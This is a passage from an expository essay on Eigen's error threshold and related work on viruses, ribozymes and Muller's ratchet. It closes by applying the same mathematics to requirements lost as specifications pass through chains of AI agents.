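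A small change to the two-class rule helps to test this. Suppose that a fraction v of the sequences other than the master are viable, and that they are scattered at random. Masters still produce σQ perfect copies per round. A viable rival produces one copy, which is perfect with probability Q and otherwise viable with probability v. The master therefore survives if

σQ > Q + v(1 − Q), or Q > v / (σ − 1 + v).

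With σ = 10 and 99% fidelity per symbol, the maximum length is 229 symbols if all mutants are viable, 293 if half are, and 517 if only 5% are. Lethal mutations raise the limit because they also kill many of the offspring of the master's rivals. Length is unlimited only when v, the fraction of mutants that are viable, is zero, because the master then has no rivals.

Takeuchi and Hogeweg (2007) answered Wilke in *Error-threshold exists in fitness landscapes with lethal mutants*. Wagner and Krall had studied genotypes arranged in a single row, where each can mutate only into its neighbours, but Takeuchi and Hogeweg used the full space of sequences. They started with a multiplicative landscape that has no threshold, in which sequences have 50 binary symbols and each error reduces fitness by 1%. When they made a random 95% of all sequences lethal, a sharp threshold appeared.

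The outcome depends on how the lethal sequences are distributed. If errors at certain positions were always fatal, those positions could be left out of the calculation and the rest of the landscape would remain multiplicative. Random lethality makes the effect of one error depend on all the others. It also leaves the master with only two or three viable single-error neighbours out of 50, which makes the landscape around it much like a single peak.

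In simulations with about 100,000 chains, Takeuchi and Hogeweg traced the population's common ancestors. At an error rate of 2.5%, the ancestors switched at random between sequences close to the master and sequences close to random. In his published response, Wilke accepted the counterexample but thought it mattered little. He maintained that the existence and position of the threshold depend on the landscape, and that the threshold has nothing to do with extinction.

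Takeuchi and Hogeweg also reply that, even where no threshold exists, selection stops being useful at error rates far below those of random copying. This seems to me the more important reply. In the exact solution for their landscape without lethal mutants, the number of correct symbols out of 50 falls smoothly as the error rate rises, to 31 at 1% and 26 at 5%, barely above the 25 expected by chance.

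### Muller's ratchet and recombination

The multiplicative landscape protects a message of any length only if the population is infinite. If each wrong symbol reduces fitness by 10% and the error rate is 1% per symbol, perfect chains make up 0.9^L of the population, where L is the message length. A population of 10,000 chains then contains an average of 52 perfect ones if the message has 50 symbols, but only 0.3 if it has 100. Eventually the population loses its last perfect chain by chance. The best remaining chains then have one error, and the population can lose those the same way.

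This process is *Muller's ratchet*, after the geneticist Hermann Muller. Each loss is permanent unless a copying error repairs a symbol, and such repairs become more likely as wrong symbols accumulate. Wilke stresses that the ratchet differs from the error threshold because it needs a finite population, while the threshold exists even in an infinite one. Length matters here only because longer chains need a larger population to keep the same number of perfect chains. In the example, every 22 additional symbols require a population ten times as large.

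*Recombination*, the exchange of segments between two chains, can reverse the ratchet. If one chain's only error is at position 3 and another's is at position 40, they can recombine to produce a chain with no errors.

The physicist David MacKay argued that populations with recombination can tolerate far more errors, and a rough calculation shows why. Suppose that each message in a population has 10,000 binary symbols, that 90% of them are right, and that the half of the population with the most right symbols reproduces in each generation. If recombination keeps shuffling the symbols, the number of right ones varies between messages with a standard deviation of 30, so the messages that reproduce have on average about 24 more right symbols than the population as a whole. It takes about 30 copying errors per message to undo this gain, rather than 24, because some errors turn wrong symbols into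 right ones.

Without recombination, the chains differ only through recent copying errors, so selection has much less variation to use. By the same reasoning, they can then tolerate only one or two errors per copy, and this number stays roughly constant as the chains get longer. With recombination, the tolerable number grows with the square root of the length.

The calculation assumes that symbols contribute independently to fitness. On a single peak, recombination between a master and a mutant may break up the only combination with any advantage. Alves and Fontanari added mating to their model and found no noteworthy difference, but the model pooled symbols, so mating had little to recombine.

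### Losing the message without dying out

Eigen's tank always holds the same number of chains, so its population cannot die out. Population geneticists call this *soft selection*, since only relative rates matter. Under *hard selection*, the population shrinks when its members leave too few offspring. If all errors are lethal, the population dies out once RQ falls below 1, where R is the number of surviving offspring the fittest type would leave if it copied itself perfectly. This condition does not depend on the selective advantage σ.

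A population can cross the error threshold without dying out, or die out before reaching it. If a master leaves 100 offspring and its mutants leave 10, the error threshold is at Q = 0.1. Below that value, the master disappears, but the mutants continue to multiply tenfold per generation, and on a single peak further errors don't harm them. If a master leaves 5 offspring and its mutants only 0.5, σ is again 10, but the population dies out at Q = 0.2, before it reaches the error threshold.

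Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, argue on these grounds that drugs which kill a virus by raising its error rate cause an extinction catastrophe, not a true error catastrophe. *Lethal Mutants and Truncated Selection Together Solve a Paradox* adds that the mode of copying matters. A bacterium is replaced by its two daughters when it divides, but an RNA template remains after being copied, so miscopying alone cannot reduce the number of templates.

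The term "error threshold" refers to several events, including extinction. Altenberg takes four others from a 2002 study by Hermisson and colleagues: a kink in the population's average rate of multiplication, the loss of the master sequence, the complete loss of genetic information, and a jump in the average number of errors. All four occur at the same error rate on the single-peak landscape, but on other landscapes they can occur at different error rates, and some may not occur at all. Altenberg gives an example with sequences of 15 symbols, each either 0 or 1, in which the population switches between mostly 0s and mostly 1s as the error rate rises. The information dips and then recovers at each of four thresholds, while the average rate of multiplication declines smoothly. He concludes that the common claim that viruses live near the error threshold may not be well defined.

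His broader conclusion, that the error rate need not restrict the length of a message, holds under soft selection, but under hard selection even the multiplicative landscape has a limit. Each added symbol lowers the average number of offspring per chain by the same factor, so if repairs are ignored, that average is R(1 − u)^L. The population survives only if L is below about (ln R)/u. With 100 offspring and an error rate of 1%, the limit is roughly 460 symbols, or 500 if repairs are included. To escape this limit as well, a longer message would have to increase the number of offspring along with the advantage of each symbol.

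## What do viruses and ribozymes show about the limit?

If selection can preserve a message only when copying introduces few enough errors, organisms with longer genomes should copy each symbol more accurately. They do, though Eigen's limit may not be the reason.

### Longer genomes, fewer errors per symbol

*Avoiding Dangerous Missense* (Drake, 2009) compares microbes with DNA genomes, from viruses and bacteria to single-celled fungi. Their genomes differ in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, yet most acquire between 0.003 and 0.004 mutations per genome in each generation, or about one mutation in 300 copies. The error rate per symbol must therefore fall in proportion as the genome gets longer. Biologists call this regularity *Drake's rule*.

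*From Molecular Genetics to Phylodynamics* tests the rule indirectly. If mutations limit how fast viruses evolve, DNA viruses with small genomes should evolve faster than those with large ones. Across 19 DNA viruses, the rate of evolution fell almost in inverse proportion to genome size, with a fitted exponent of −0.91 (standard error 0.22). Exact inverse proportion would give −1.

This matches the slope in Eigen's formula but not the level. At 0.0035 errors per copied genome, a master sequence can survive with an advantage of less than half a percent. *Fidelity in Archaeal Information Processing* notes that the observed rate is far below the predicted maximum of one error per copied genome. DNA microbes copy about 300 times more accurately than that maximum requires, so something other than the error threshold probably sets their error rates.

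Drake favours the view that error rates reflect a trade-off. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, but more accurate copying also burdens the organism, so evolution stops improving accuracy when the added burden would outweigh the benefit. Heat-loving microbes offer a test, because mutations that hardly matter at moderate temperatures often do serious damage at high ones. Two such species have error rates about one-fifth of the usual value, as expected from this trade-off.

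According to another explanation, the *drift-barrier hypothesis*, smaller populations should end up with less accurate copying. Selection cannot act on an improvement so small that chance outweighs it, and chance matters more in smaller populations. *Evolution of a minimal cell* reports about 3 × 10^−8 mutations per nucleotide per generation in the bacterium *Mycoplasma mycoides*, the highest rate on record for a cellular organism. For a genome of about a million nucleotides, that is 0.03 mutations per copy, ten times what Drake's rule predicts. A strain with its genome cut down to little more than the essential genes had the same rate per nucleotide. Shortening a genome does not by itself change how accurately the cell copies it, because any adjustment has to evolve.

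Shadrin and Parkhomchuk (2014), in *Drake's rule as a consequence of approaching channel capacity*, disagree that microbes copy their genomes more accurately than they need to. In their model, genomes hold nearly as much information as their mutation rates permit, so the observed rates are close to the maximum. This conflicts with Eigen's formula less than it seems to, because the formula's limit of 2.3 errors per copy applies to a master with a tenfold advantage, and a genome full of symbols that each add a tiny advantage tolerates far fewer. Drake's rule can't be used to choose between these accounts, because all of them fit the inverse relation between length and error rate.

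The relation may also run the other way, with high error rates keeping genomes short. *Evolution of Genome Size in Asexual Digital Organisms* describes self-copying computer programs that evolved at different mutation rates. Programs with high mutation rates stayed compact and packed several functions into the same few symbols, so a single error did more damage. This strengthened the selection for short genomes.

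RNA viruses are much closer to Eigen's limit. According to *Increased Fidelity Reduces Poliovirus Fitness and Virulence under Selective Pressure in Mice*, they make about one error per 1,000 to 100,000 nucleotides. Poliovirus has a genome of about 7,400 nucleotides, so at one error per 10,000, a copy would contain 0.7 errors on average, and the master would have to multiply roughly twice as fast as its competitors. Coronavirus genomes are around 30,000 nucleotides long, so at the same error rate a copy would contain three errors on average, and the master would have to multiply 20 times as fast.

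Coronaviruses, unlike most RNA viruses, have an enzyme for *proofreading*. A polymerase, the enzyme that builds the new chain, sometimes adds a nucleotide that does not pair with the template. The proofreading enzyme can cut off the mismatched nucleotide while it is still at the growing end, and the polymerase can then add another. Once the chain has grown past the error, it is much harder to remove. In experiments with the 2003 SARS virus and a drug that causes copying errors, viruses with disabled proofreading accumulated 16 times as many mutations as viruses that could proofread. A 16-fold reduction would bring three errors per copy down to about 0.2. But the virus still multiplied in cell culture without proofreading, so a genome of this length does not require it, at least in the laboratory.

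### Poliovirus and ribavirin

A more direct test is to raise one organism's error rate and observe the effect. The drug ribavirin makes this possible because it resembles a nucleotide, so the viral polymerase builds it into new RNA. When that RNA serves as a template, ribavirin can pair with either C or U, which causes mutations.

In *RNA virus error catastrophe*, Crotty, Cameron and Andino (2001) gave poliovirus-infected cells enough ribavirin to increase mutations 9.7-fold. After a single round of infection, the viral genomes had lost 99.3% of their ability to start a new infection. Crotty and colleagues presented this result as direct evidence of error catastrophe, the usual name for what happens beyond the error threshold.

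*Pushing viruses over the error threshold*, on virology.ws, describes a graph of infectivity against the number of mutations per genome. Infectivity is about 30% at two mutations and almost zero at seven. A smooth loss of working copies, with no threshold, would produce much the same figures. If each mutation had a fixed chance of disabling the genome, and 30% of genomes with an average of two mutations still worked, then 1.5% would still work at an average of seven.

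The 99.3% loss can also be explained without an error threshold. The dose of ribavirin raised the count to about 15 mutations per genome, about 13 more than usual. *Replicative Homeostasis III*, which argues against error catastrophe as an account of viral infections, cites measurements in which about 40% of single random mutations were lethal to RNA viruses. If that holds for poliovirus and mutations occur independently, 13 extra mutations would leave e^(−5.2), or 0.55%, of the genomes working. The measured figure was 0.7%. The close agreement is partly luck, since 40% is a rough estimate, but ordinary damage from mutations can clearly account for a loss of this size.

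One round of infection also cannot show whether selection would preserve the message over many rounds. Crotty and colleagues measured the fraction of genomes that still worked, which is close to Q, but a low Q puts a population beyond the threshold only if σQ is below 1. The result does not establish extinction either, because with 0.7% of infectivity left, a virus that would otherwise start more than about 140 new infections per infected cell could still maintain itself.

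There is good evidence that mutation is what harms poliovirus here. A ribavirin-resistant strain has one altered amino acid in its polymerase, and it makes fewer errors than the original even without the drug. The same change also makes the virus less fit and less virulent in mice. However, a more accurate polymerase would protect a virus against both extinction and crossing the error threshold, so the resistant strain doesn't show which of them the drug causes.

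In other viruses, ribavirin may hardly act through mutation at all. It also inhibits a cellular enzyme that helps make GTP, the form of G that polymerases use. *Structure and functionality in flavivirus NS-proteins* concludes that ribavirin acts on flaviviruses, which include the dengue and yellow fever viruses, mainly by causing a shortage of GTP. *Lethal Mutagenesis of RNA Viruses and Approved Drugs with Antiviral Mutagenic Activity* also lists effects on the immune response and protein production, and describes the mechanism as largely unresolved. A fall in infections among patients taking ribavirin is therefore weak evidence about copying errors.

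Researchers have nevertheless driven viruses extinct by raising their error rates. *Arenaviruses and Lethal Mutagenesis* traces this work to experiments by John Holland and colleagues, who found that poliovirus and vesicular stomatitis virus tolerated very little additional mutation. Researchers later used mutagens (chemicals that cause mutations) to extinguish lymphocytic choriomeningitis virus and foot-and-mouth disease virus. Extinction was more likely when the viruses were few and already multiplied poorly.

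That detail suggests ordinary extinction, because slowing the master and its mutants equally would not move Eigen's threshold. *A Multi-Step Process of Viral Adaptation to a Mutagenic Nucleoside Analogue* treats such extinctions as confirming a prediction of quasispecies theory, but the viruses could also have died out on a fitness landscape with no error threshold. The paper also describes a virus that escaped extinction by changing the kinds of copying errors it made.

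### A virus that grew faster with more errors

Springman and colleagues (2010) ran a longer experiment with T7, a bacterial virus with a DNA genome of about 40,000 symbols. They grew large populations for 200 generations with a mutagen that caused about four non-lethal mutations per genome per generation, hundreds of times the natural rate. Standard theory predicted a large fall in fitness. If all four mutations were harmful and no other mutation helped the virus, the average number of offspring should have settled at e^(−4), or about 2%, of what it would be without the harmful mutations.

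Fitness rose instead, because adaptation hid the damage done by the mutagen. The average infected cell released about 80% fewer viruses than before. But fitness was measured as growth rate, which also depends on how quickly a virus infects cells and completes its cycle. Twenty-eight mutations became common, many of them in genes for copying DNA, and they had presumably helped the virus adapt to the mutagen.

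The average genome ended with about 245 mutations, so the original sequence had effectively disappeared. Under a strict reading of Eigen's model, this would count as losing the master sequence, but the virus was multiplying faster than at the start. The experiment showed neither an error threshold nor extinction. Predictions of both assume that the fittest sequence is already present, which is often untrue in a new environment. In that case, mutations destroy some of the original sequence but also supply parts of a fitter one.

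### Two ribozymes copy a third

The clearest case of an error threshold comes from RNA enzymes, or *ribozymes*. Like a protein enzyme, a ribozyme folds into a shape that speeds up a chemical reaction, but because it is RNA, another enzyme can copy it. In *RNA-catalyzed evolution of catalytic RNA* (2024), Papastavrou, Horning and Joyce used one ribozyme to copy another.

The ribozyme they copied was the hammerhead, a chain of about 34 nucleotides that cuts RNA. Twelve of its nucleotides hardly tolerate any change. They copied it with two polymerase ribozymes, the older 52-2 and its more accurate descendant 71-89. They had evolved 71-89 through 18 further rounds of selection, which kept a polymerase only if it built a working copy of a large and demanding ribozyme. A few errors were enough to ruin that copy, so the selection also favored accuracy.

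In each round of the main experiment, the polymerase first copied the hammerhead into its negative, then copied the negative back into a hammerhead. Over this cycle, 52-2 copied 81.4% of nucleotides correctly and 71-89 copied 89.1%. The new hammerheads were attached to magnetic beads by a piece of RNA that a working hammerhead could cut. Protein enzymes multiplied those that cut themselves loose, and the copies went on to the next round.

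Over eight rounds the two lineages diverged.

| | Copied by 52-2 | Copied by 71-89 |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity per nucleotide over a full cycle | 81.4% | 89.1% |
| Mutations by round 3 | at least 5 in more than half of the chains | 3 on average |
| Mutations later on | more than 10 in most chains by round 6 | fewer than 5 on average in round 8 |
| Average difference between two chains in round 8 | about 50% | about 20% |
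| Cutting activity in round 8 | barely detectable | maintained |

The accurately copied lineage survived, and selection enriched new variants in it. These cut RNA slightly less well than the original but were much easier for the polymerase to copy, so their overall fitness was higher. In the other lineage, nearly every chain had a different sequence, and selection could no longer enrich any of them.

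As in Eigen's tank, the population could not die out, because the protein enzymes multiplied whatever came off the beads. The inaccurate lineage lost its message while its molecules remained plentiful, which fits an error threshold rather than extinction. To check whether the protein enzymes had favoured particular sequences, Papastavrou and colleagues put the round 7 populations through the protein steps alone, and the populations hardly changed.

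If all 12 conserved nucleotides must be copied correctly, 8.5% of copies are correct at the lower fidelity and 25% at the higher one. By Eigen's formula, working hammerheads would need a 12-fold advantage over the rest in the lower-fidelity lineage and a fourfold advantage in the higher-fidelity one. A real advantage between those values would explain why only the lower-fidelity lineage failed. The estimate is crude, because the primers (short starter chains) supplied a few of the conserved nucleotides and other parts of the hammerhead also have to pair with each other.

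Some doubt remains about the cause because the experiment compared two sets of conditions as well as two ribozymes. The polymerases worked at different magnesium concentrations, 200 and 50 millimolar, and high magnesium itself reduces accuracy. The threshold probably lies between the two fidelities, but an experiment with one lineage for each polymerase can't locate it exactly. An experiment that varied the fidelity in small steps with everything else fixed would be more convincing.

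### Spiegelman's shrinking RNA

Selection kept the hammerhead working because only hammerheads that cut RNA got into the next round. A much older experiment selected only for speed. Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, took the RNA genome of Qβ, a virus of bacteria, and put it in a test tube with nucleotides and the protein enzyme that copies it. After 20 minutes they moved a small sample to a fresh tube, and they repeated this 74 times. As the experiment went on, they cut the time between transfers to five minutes to favour the molecules that finished first.

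The RNA could no longer produce infectious virus after the fourth transfer. By the 74th, it had lost 83% of its length. The short RNA incorporated nucleotides 2.6 times as fast as the original and needed 17% as many per chain, so complete molecules appeared about 15 times as fast.

The mass reported in the 1967 paper for the final molecule corresponds to roughly 500 nucleotides. Popular accounts often say that a genome of about 4,500 nucleotides shrank to 218 in 74 generations, and *Viruses and Evolution* has it shrinking from 4,217 to 218. The figure of 218 seems to belong to another short RNA that Spiegelman's group described later. The 74 steps were also transfers, not generations. Each transfer diluted the RNA 12.5-fold, so the RNA had to double between three and four times per transfer to maintain its concentration, or about 270 times in all.

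Copying errors produced the shorter molecules, but more accurate copying would not have preserved the genes. Compared with the final variant, the complete genome had a σ of about 1/15, so σQ would have been far below 1 even at perfect fidelity. The genes were useful only for infecting bacteria and building virus particles, and neither mattered once Mills and colleagues supplied everything needed for copying in the tube. The RNA still needed the sequence that the copying enzyme recognises. *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution* notes that this sequence survived, while all three genes originally encoded in the RNA disappeared.

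What selection preserves depends on what a molecule must do to be copied. When Spiegelman's group copied the same RNA with a little ethidium bromide, a chemical that interferes with copying, 25 transfers produced an RNA with three mutations that made it more resistant to the chemical.

### Eigen's paradox

Mills and colleagues supplied a finished enzyme, but the first replicators had none and, according to Eigen's paradox, could not preserve a sequence long enough to encode one. The shrinking RNA makes the paradox worse, because a chain that benefits from an enzyme without encoding it can replicate faster than one that also carries the gene.

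Ribozymes remove part of the difficulty. If RNA can be both message and enzyme, copying can improve before translation into protein evolves. But a ribozyme must still copy RNA accurately enough to preserve its own sequence, and existing ones fall far short. With the 71-89 ribozyme's fidelity of 89.1%, a chain of 100 nucleotides that all had to be right would need an advantage of about 100,000-fold. Eigen had hoped that base pairing alone would give a fidelity of almost 99%, at least under ideal conditions.

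Researchers have proposed several ways out, and each changes a different part of Eigen's formula.

| Proposal | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Better polymerases and proofreading | Raises q, the fidelity per symbol |
| Hypercycles | Shortens each separately copied piece |
| Compartments | Raises σ for pieces that help the others |
| Ribozymes that tolerate mutations | Reduces how many symbols must be right |
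| Smaller polymerases | Shortens the message itself |

Accuracy could have improved gradually. A slightly better polymerase can preserve a slightly longer ribozyme, which may be a better polymerase. The evolution of 71-89 shows one such improvement, although protein enzymes did the copying between rounds and researchers chose the task. Modern cells are much more accurate because, in addition to the polymerase's choice of nucleotide, they use proofreading during copying and repair afterwards. Together the three reduce errors in DNA to between one per million and one per ten billion nucleotides. Proofreading and repair need long genes, so they explain how genomes could grow once accurate copying had begun, but not how it began.

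Eigen and Schuster proposed the *hypercycle*, a ring of short RNAs in which each helps the next one to multiply. At 99% fidelity, a message of 300 nucleotides needs a 20-fold advantage as a single chain, but if it is split into three chains of 100, each needs only a 2.7-fold advantage. If the message were only split, the three chains would compete for nucleotides and the fastest would displace the others. In a hypercycle, a chain that becomes rare slows the one that depends on it, and eventually the whole ring, so all three can persist.

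The ring is vulnerable to parasites. A copying error can produce a chain that receives help from its predecessor but gives none to its successor. If this chain receives more help than the original, or copies faster because it is shorter, it takes over and the ring collapses. *Survival of RNA Replicators Is Much Easier in Protocells* points out that parasites can also arise from random chemical synthesis and that they destroy any such system unless something favours cooperation. More accurate copying would make parasites rarer but would not remove the advantage of those that appear.

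*Biomathematical enzyme kinetics model of prebiotic autocatalytic RNA networks* describes an experiment in which RNA fragments joined into ribozymes that helped to build one another. Rings of three ribozymes grew cooperatively. The fragments were ready-made, so the experiment tested cooperation but not the copying of a long message. The paper also models a defence against parasites, in which some parasites degenerate into catalysts that attack other parasites.

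Compartments address the parasites more directly. Suppose small droplets or primitive cells each hold their own mixture of RNAs. Within a cell, a parasite multiplies faster than the polymerase that copies it. But a cell full of parasites has few working polymerases, so it grows slowly and leaves fewer daughter cells. When a cell divides, its molecules are split at random, so some daughters receive few parasites or none, and these grow fastest. A useful RNA therefore benefits from helping its cell grow, an advantage it doesn't have in open solution.

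RNAs on a surface get a weaker version of this protection, because a polymerase mostly copies its neighbours, which are often its relatives. *Survival of RNA Replicators* concludes that RNAs survive more easily in cells than on surfaces. Neither arrangement makes copying more accurate. A cell with many different RNAs also still has to pass on at least one good copy of each.

Real ribozymes may also need less accuracy than a strict count of nucleotides suggests, because many mutations leave their function intact. Kun, Santos and Szathmáry (2005) used mutation studies of two ribozymes to estimate how much this relaxes the threshold. They calculated that at a fidelity of 99.9%, selection could maintain well over 7,000 nucleotides, enough for about 100 short RNA genes. At the same fidelity, a single peak with a tenfold advantage allows 2,301 nucleotides. Szilágyi, Kun and Szathmáry (2014), in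 *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes*, found that the share of single mutations that are harmless is a good guide to the share of harmless combinations of mutations. This is useful because experimenters can measure the effects of single mutations but could not test every combination.

The estimate of 7,000 nucleotides is for a ribozyme with 99.9% fidelity, not for the ribozymes we have. The ribozyme 71-89 makes about 100 times as many errors, so if the limit shrinks in proportion, it could maintain a genome of about 65 nucleotides.

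The remaining way around the limit is a smaller polymerase, and progress on this has been unexpected. *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?* reports that polymerase ribozymes could extend a chain by 14 nucleotides in 2001 and build chains of more than 200 by 2013. The 2013 ribozyme could make chains longer than itself, but only from suitable templates, and it could not copy its own sequence. *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand* introduces QT45, which has only 45 nucleotides. QT45 also copies folded templates and has made a 33-nucleotide hammerhead ribozyme, both of which had previously required much larger ribozymes.

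QT45 adds nucleotides three at a time, in ice that contains pockets of salty water. *Brave new RNA world(s)* reports that QT45 built its complementary strand from a random mixture of triplets with a fidelity of 94.1% per nucleotide. At that fidelity, 6.5% of such strands would be perfect. Copying the strand back at the same fidelity would leave 0.4% perfect after a full cycle, so if every nucleotide mattered, the master would need an advantage of about 240. If QT45 tolerates as many mutations as the ribozymes that Kun and colleagues studied, its 45 nucleotides might fit within the relaxed limit, which would be about 60 nucleotides for a full cycle.

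That comparison is generous, because QT45 made its copy from a set of triplets that the researchers had chosen to match. Leaving out most of the wrong triplets prevents many errors that a random mixture would allow. The two reactions were also separate and did not yet form a self-sustaining cycle. Speed is a more immediate obstacle than accuracy, because yields were about 0.2% in 72 days. If that means two copies per thousand templates, a template would need about a century to produce one copy of itself and would have to last that long without decaying.

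## What happens to a message copied without selection?

If intact copies multiply no faster than flawed ones, σ is 1, so ln σ is 0 and Eigen's limit on length, ln σ / (−ln q), is zero. The two-class rule for the tank then reduces to x′ = Qx, so each round multiplies the share of perfect copies by Q, and nothing raises it again. Unless copying is perfect, even a message of one symbol is gradually lost.

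*Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution* gives a length limit that allows for harmless errors. This limit is also proportional to ln σ, so without selection (σ = 1) it is still zero as long as some errors do harm.

Animals carry messages that are copied without selection, such as genes they no longer use. The gene for enamelin, a protein of tooth enamel, is useless to a mammal without enamel, so selection no longer removes its copying errors. Biologists can detect this by comparing the rate of mutations that alter the protein with the rate of those that leave it unchanged. The ratio is about 1 when selection does not act on the gene, and lower when selection removes harmful changes. *Molecular Tooth Decay* reports a ratio of 0.51 for lineages with a working enamelin gene and 1.02 for lineages with a defunct one. In *Molecular Decay of the Tooth Gene Enamelin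 (ENAM)*, Meredith and colleagues found errors that garble the protein or cut it short in every armadillo they examined. No lineage in their study regained enamel after the gene had decayed.

The decay is slow, though. *The Gastric Phenotype in the Cypriniform Loaches* cites a finding by Marshall and colleagues that animals are very unlikely to regain a trait lost for more than 10 million years. Until then, enough of the genetic message may remain to restore it. A specification only has to last until the work is done, and a message can stay useful for a long time without selection if copying is accurate enough.

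### A budget for length times depth

Suppose a specification of L requirements passes through d hops before an agent acts on it. If losses are independent and no agent restores a lost requirement, all L requirements have to get through d copying steps each. The chance that the specification arrives complete is

(q^L)^d = q^(Ld).

For this chance to be at least P, the product of length and depth must satisfy

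Ld ≤ ln(1/P) / (−ln q) ≈ ln(1/P) / (1 − q).

The unit of this budget is the requirement-hop, one requirement carried across one hop.

If a specification of 40 requirements passes through 5 hops, and each hop copies each requirement correctly 99% of the time, the whole specification arrives intact only 13% of the time, because all 200 individual copies must be correct. The 99% is illustrative, not a measurement of any language model. Each requirement has a 95% chance of surviving all 5 hops, so on average 38 of the 40 arrive. An engineer who spot-checks a few requirements will probably find nothing wrong.

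At an error rate of one in 100 per requirement per hop, a specification has an even chance of arriving complete if the number of requirements multiplied by the number of hops is about 69. That allows 69 requirements over one hop, 23 over three, or 7 over ten. For a 90% chance, the product has to be about 10, which allows two requirements over five hops. Delivering all 40 requirements over five hops with 90% reliability would require an error rate of about one in 1,900.

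Only requirements that the last agent needs count toward L. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* reports that Eigen and his co-workers similarly did not count gene segments with no effect on replication toward the maximum length.

The budget has the same form as Eigen's limit, with 1/P in place of σ and Ld in place of L, so 69 appears in both but with different meanings. With a twofold advantage and 99% fidelity, selection can preserve up to 69 symbols through any number of rounds, because it makes up for each round's losses before the next. Without selection, 69 is the total number of requirement-hops available for the whole chain.

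The table shows the chance of an intact copy at 99% fidelity without selection. The last column gives the lasting share of intact copies in a large population if those copies have a tenfold advantage.

| Length | 1 hop | 5 hops | 20 hops | Kept indefinitely with σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 61% | 13% | 89% |
| 40 | 67% | 13% | 0.03% | 63% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.7% | practically 0 | 30% |
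| 200 | 13% | 0.004% | practically 0 | 4% |
| 300 | 5% | practically 0 | practically 0 | none |

Without selection, a message has no critical length. The chance of a complete copy depends only on the product of length and depth, so it is 13% for 10 requirements over 20 hops, 40 over 5 or 200 over 1. Someone who designs a chain of agents can double the requirements at the same risk by halving the hops, but has to decide how much risk is acceptable. With selection, the critical length is 229 symbols at any depth. A message of 200 symbols persists after a million rounds, while one of 300 cannot persist.

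### How far to trust the formula

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) states the assumptions behind this kind of formula for chains of agents under attack. If each of d agents fails independently with the same probability V, and no agent corrects another's errors, the chain fails with probability 1 − (1 − V)^d. Each hop has a 33% chance of losing at least one of 40 requirements. With V = 33%, the list has an 87% chance of being incomplete after five hops, which is consistent with the 13% chance above that it is complete.

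If later agents can repair earlier errors, the formula only gives an upper bound on failure. Errors that tend to occur together also make the chain more reliable than the formula suggests. For example, agents built on the same model may all tend to drop the same kind of requirement, so most of the loss happens at the first hop. Maloyan cautions that for three or more agents, the correlations between pairs are not enough to show whether the formula overestimates or underestimates failure.

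Some evidence suggests that failures accumulate from one handoff to the next. In *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, Rong He (2026) fitted a formula of this form to 1,012 annotated records of multi-agent runs and estimated that about one brief in sixteen goes off-target. At that rate, half of all chains would contain at least one off-target brief after 11 handoffs.

The evidence for the formula itself is weaker than the number of records suggests. The failure rate rose clearly with the number of handoffs in one of the five agent frameworks and less clearly in another. In the other three, the number of handoffs hardly varied. Failing runs also tend to loop and log extra handoffs, so part of the rise may be due to failures causing handoffs.

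### A requirement with two possible values

An agent may get a requirement backwards, and a later agent may accidentally reverse it again. The budget doesn't account for this because it treats every lost requirement as permanently lost. *Broadcasting on Trees and the Ising Model* (Evans, Kenyon and colleagues, 2000) studies a two-valued symbol that flips with probability ε each time it is copied. In the billing software, the symbol could represent whether to round tax on each line or on the total.

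Let p be the probability that the current copy agrees with the original. The next copy agrees if the current one is right and the hop leaves it alone, or if it is wrong and the hop reverses it:

p′ = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε.

Subtracting ½ from both sides gives p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½), so each hop multiplies the margin over one half by 1 − 2ε. The original agrees with itself, which makes the starting margin ½. After d hops, the probability of agreement is

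½(1 + (1 − 2ε)^d).

At an error rate of 1%, the chance that a given requirement is right is 95% after 5 hops, 68% after 50 and 57% after 100. Without accidental repairs, it would be 95%, 61% and 37%. The repairs hardly matter in short chains. After five hops, they raise the chance that all 40 requirements are right from 13.4% to 14.0%.

In long chains, reversals keep agreement from falling below 50%, the level expected from a coin toss. They are the two-valued counterpart of back mutation, which Bull and colleagues note is the only thing that can maintain the original type beyond the error threshold. If an agent omits a requirement altogether, agreement can fall below 50%, because later agents have nothing to reverse.

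### No later hop can recover what its input has lost

The probability that a copy agrees with the original can make the copy look more informative than it is. *Mutual information* measures how much one thing reveals about another. It is zero if the two are independent, and one bit if the first always settles an evenly balanced yes-or-no question about the second. Evans and his co-authors show that, with an error rate of ε per hop, a copy of a two-valued symbol carries at most (1 − 2ε)^(2d) bits about the original after d hops. At 1% error, a copy still agrees with the original 57% of the time after 100 hops, but carries less than 0.02 of a bit about it.

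Information about the original can only stay the same or decrease along the chain. Let X be the original, Y the brief that an agent receives and Z the brief that it writes. If the agent's only source of information about X is Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I stands for mutual information. This is the *data-processing inequality*, and it applies however capable the agent is.

Suppose two firms order billing software with identical specifications, except that one wants tax rounded on each line and the other wants it rounded on the total. For both firms, the first agent writes "calculate tax correctly". The two subagents have the same brief, so if they work in the same way, they are equally likely to round by line. Anything that makes this more likely helps the first firm and hurts the second. However carefully the subagents reason about the brief, they can't tell which firm it came from.

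Eigen and Schuster wrote in 1977, in a passage Altenberg quotes, that information would "disintegrate irreversibly" beyond the error threshold. In a chain without selection, every loss of information is irreversible from the first hop on, even when the right value returns by chance. An agent that reads "round on the total" can't tell whether the requirement has always been right or was changed and later changed back.

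### Where a good guess comes from

A subagent can still get a missing requirement right. Suppose 80% of firms round tax by line, and the subagent has learned this from other billing systems. When it reads "calculate tax correctly", it rounds by line, which is right for 80% of firms.

This does not contradict the data-processing inequality, because the information came from other firms' systems through the subagent's training, not from this firm's specification. Mossel's *Survey* notes that someone who has seen no copy can still be right as often as the most common value occurs, by always guessing that value. Only success above that rate suggests that information got through. An experiment on chains of agents therefore needs requirements that a reader could not guess, or it may count a good guess as a faithful copy.

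The guess is always wrong for the other 20% of firms. These firms have unusual needs, and they had the best reason to write the requirement down.

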